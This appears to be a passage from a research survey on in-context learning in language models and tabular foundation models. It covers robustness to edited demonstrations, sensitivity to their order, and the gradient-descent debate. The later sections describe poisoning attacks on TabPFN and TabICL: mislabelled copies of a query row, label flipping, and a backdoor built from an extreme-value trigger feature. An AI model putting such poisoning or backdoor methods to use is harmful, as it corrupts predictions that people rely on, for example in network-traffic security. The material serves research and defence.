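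With 32 such demonstrations, accuracy on ordinary queries fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, the researchers replaced demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." This caused only mild losses, so the damage came from the content of the edited sentences, not just from having fewer useful ones.

A linear classifier could fail on the same prompts. Suppose one of its features is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative word, and another marks whether the sentence is negated. Negation reverses the label, but a linear model can only add the two features. If a share ρ of the demonstrations contain a negation, the best weight on the word is 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as for randomly flipped labels. A negated "wonderful" with a negative label therefore affects the word's weight as a wrong label would, and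 once more than half of the demonstrations are negated, the classifier gets queries without a negation wrong.

Llama-2-7B held up better. Its accuracy was 94.7% with 16 of 32 demonstrations edited and 72.9% with 28 edited. Prior knowledge probably helped, as it did with flipped labels.

Larger and newer models lost less accuracy. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models lost almost none, while smaller versions in both families lost accuracy when most of the demonstrations were edited. Qiu and colleagues tested models on hard logic puzzles, adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises in all eight demonstrations. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 75.0% to 69.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

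Size did not always help, since the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models both lost accuracy on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. Overall, though, the results conflict with Shi and colleagues' account, in which larger models take in more irrelevant features and should therefore be easier to distract. Following flipped labels and being distracted by irrelevant material seem to be separate tendencies that size affects in opposite directions.

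### Order, and the doubt about gradient descent

Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent on the whole prompt all give the same prediction whatever the order of the demonstrations, but language models are sensitive to order. Jiao and colleagues found that the damage done by the same corruption depended on its position. Disabling the early heads they had identified reduced this variation by only 12% to 23%.

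Qiu and colleagues compared four ways of placing edited demonstrations in the sentiment task. The table shows accuracy in percent when 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited.

| Placement of the edited demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 88.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| First 24 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 89.8 |
| Middle 24 | 74.8 | 95.9 | 93.5 |
| Last 24, nearest the query | 77.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 |

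Position affects all three models, but not in the same way. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that Llama-2-7B is sensitive to demonstrations near the query. The other two models degrade most when the edited demonstrations come first.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use the order of demonstrations to argue against the gradient-descent account. If in-context learning were equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would have to affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent is unaffected because it averages over the demonstrations, but the outputs of LLaMA-7B varied across ten orderings of eight demonstrations from a news classification task.

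The argument rules out exact equivalence with any method that ignores order, including least squares, but a close approximation is still possible. Garg and colleagues' regression model also processed its demonstrations in sequence, yet it came close to least squares on clean prompts. Algorithms that process one demonstration at a time can also depend on order.

Shen and colleagues' broader objection is that even if some weights make a transformer run gradient descent, training a language model may not produce them. Language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, not to solve regression prompts, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product.

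Two of their supporting arguments are weaker. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much denser. But rotating the coordinates of the token vectors turns a sparse construction into a dense one that computes the same function. They also observe that GPT-J's in-context accuracy stayed about the same over a stretch of training while its weights kept changing, but this is also compatible with a single algorithm because many sets of weights can compute the same function.

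They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent on all or some of LLaMA-7B's weights, using several datasets and numbers of demonstrations. The two methods changed the model's output distribution in different ways. This is good evidence that prompting does not have the same effect as fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against the regression studies' proposal that the model fits a small implicit model to the demonstrations.

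*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examines a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a language model's internal activations in similar ways. It repeats the comparison with a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model and with the same model before any training, when it can't learn in context. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention outputs was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15. The paper also shows that one of the original measures gives two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25 if the changes are large enough.

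Deutch and colleagues then looked for a version of gradient descent that matches in-context learning more closely. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas an ordinary gradient also depends on later layers. A variant that updates each layer separately raised the first similarity score from 0.10 to 0.17 and the second from 0.27 to 0.34. These scores are still low, but they do not rule out a looser correspondence.

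The question was still open in 2025, when *Learning without training* called implicit gradient descent a hypothesis. The paper added that tests on standard transformers had mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs, which are only a small part of what language models read.

### Tabular models and copied rows

The objection about training mostly does not apply to tabular foundation models. Models such as TabPFN and TabICL train mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables, and they predict the label of a new row from labelled rows in their context. Of the models in practical use, they are the most similar to the transformers in the regression studies.

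Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a simple attack on two recent versions. An attacker who wants the wrong label for a particular row copies that row, gives the copy the wrong label, and puts it in the context in place of another row. The tests covered 30 public two-class datasets, with contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows and one to five copies, which never made up more than 1.2% of the context.

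One copy with the wrong label flipped 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the true label flipped only one correct prediction across all the models, datasets and numbers of copies tested, and a single such copy fixed 79% of TabICL's errors and 84% of TabPFN's. Performance on other rows barely changed, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

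Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The table shows the share of correct predictions that one wrong copy flipped.

| Model | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | 65% |
| TabICL | 53% |
| CatBoost | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

The regression account describes logistic regression best. In a linear fit, adding a copy of the query changes the prediction in proportion to the query's leverage, which averages d/n, the number of features divided by the number of rows. With 20 features and 2,400 rows, that is about 0.008, so it would take about 60 mislabeled copies of the query to change the answer of a linear classifier with a score of 0.5 for the true class.

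A random forest is vulnerable for the opposite reason. Each tree trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of containing any given row. A fully grown tree trained on the copy usually sends the query to the same leaf and returns the copy's label, so the wrong label gets a majority of the votes.

The tabular models also respond to what is near the query. Alparslan measured this in TabPFN, whose final step is a weighted vote over the labels in the context. When one copy flipped a prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, and genuine rows of the wrong class received 45%, about four times as much as without the attack. The copy's effect is therefore larger than its own vote, because it also changes how the model weighs the other rows. In a GD++ network, a label can't change the weight of other rows in this way. Three copies together received 72% of the weight.

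TabICL has no such vote. One wrong copy rotated the query's internal representation toward the average of the wrong class, while the class averages hardly moved. After the attack, flipped queries were surrounded by rows of the wrong class, although hardly any of their nearest neighbours had belonged to it before.

Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence, since a model can't verify the labels in its context. The models' behaviour did resemble sensible inference in some respects. They followed the label on the copy, responded more strongly to more copies, and resisted the copy's label when the context also held a genuine duplicate with the true label. A single copy should outweigh everything else if the model expects nearly exact labels, but not if it expects frequent errors.

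*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that are not tied to a single query. The models had to separate benign from malicious network traffic in two datasets, with 2,000 context rows per run. Relabelling malicious rows as benign did little harm at low rates. At the highest rate, 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate on the first dataset and 99.6% on the second, while TabICL fell to 88.2% and 86.9%. A vote, like the sign of a linear classifier, can stay correct when a minority of labels are wrong, but TabICL's drop in accuracy shows that models don't always have this tolerance.

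A backdoor attack needed far fewer rows. The researchers set selected features in 10 malicious rows to an extreme value (10 on a standardised scale) and labelled the rows benign. They then gave malicious test rows the same extreme value. TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of these test rows as benign on the first dataset and 100% on the second. TabICL classified 99.7% as benign on both. Accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99% even with many more poisoned rows.

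Leverage explains part of this. If the trigger sits in one feature, the poisoned rows are 0.5% of the context but have inputs 10 times the usual size, so they receive about a third of the weight on that feature. That would move a linear classifier's score a third of the way from malicious to benign. The answer changes at the halfway point, so the attack would need to poison about 1% of the rows, or fewer if the trigger covered several features. The tabular models were more sensitive than this linear classifier would be, but a least-squares fit would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

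Nassiri and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, and its accuracy did not change under label flipping or the backdoor. But they trained it on clean rows in both tests, so the result doesn't show that XGBoost resists poisoning. Alparslan made a fairer comparison by giving every model the same poisoned rows, and found that CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, was about as vulnerable as TabICL.

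In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and picked rows close to the opposite class. The attacker chose up to 20% of the context this way, and none of the models became systematically less accurate. This fits the regression account, in which exact labels cause no bias, but the models were already more than 99% accurate on both datasets. Harder tables, where the choice of rows matters more, would be a better test.
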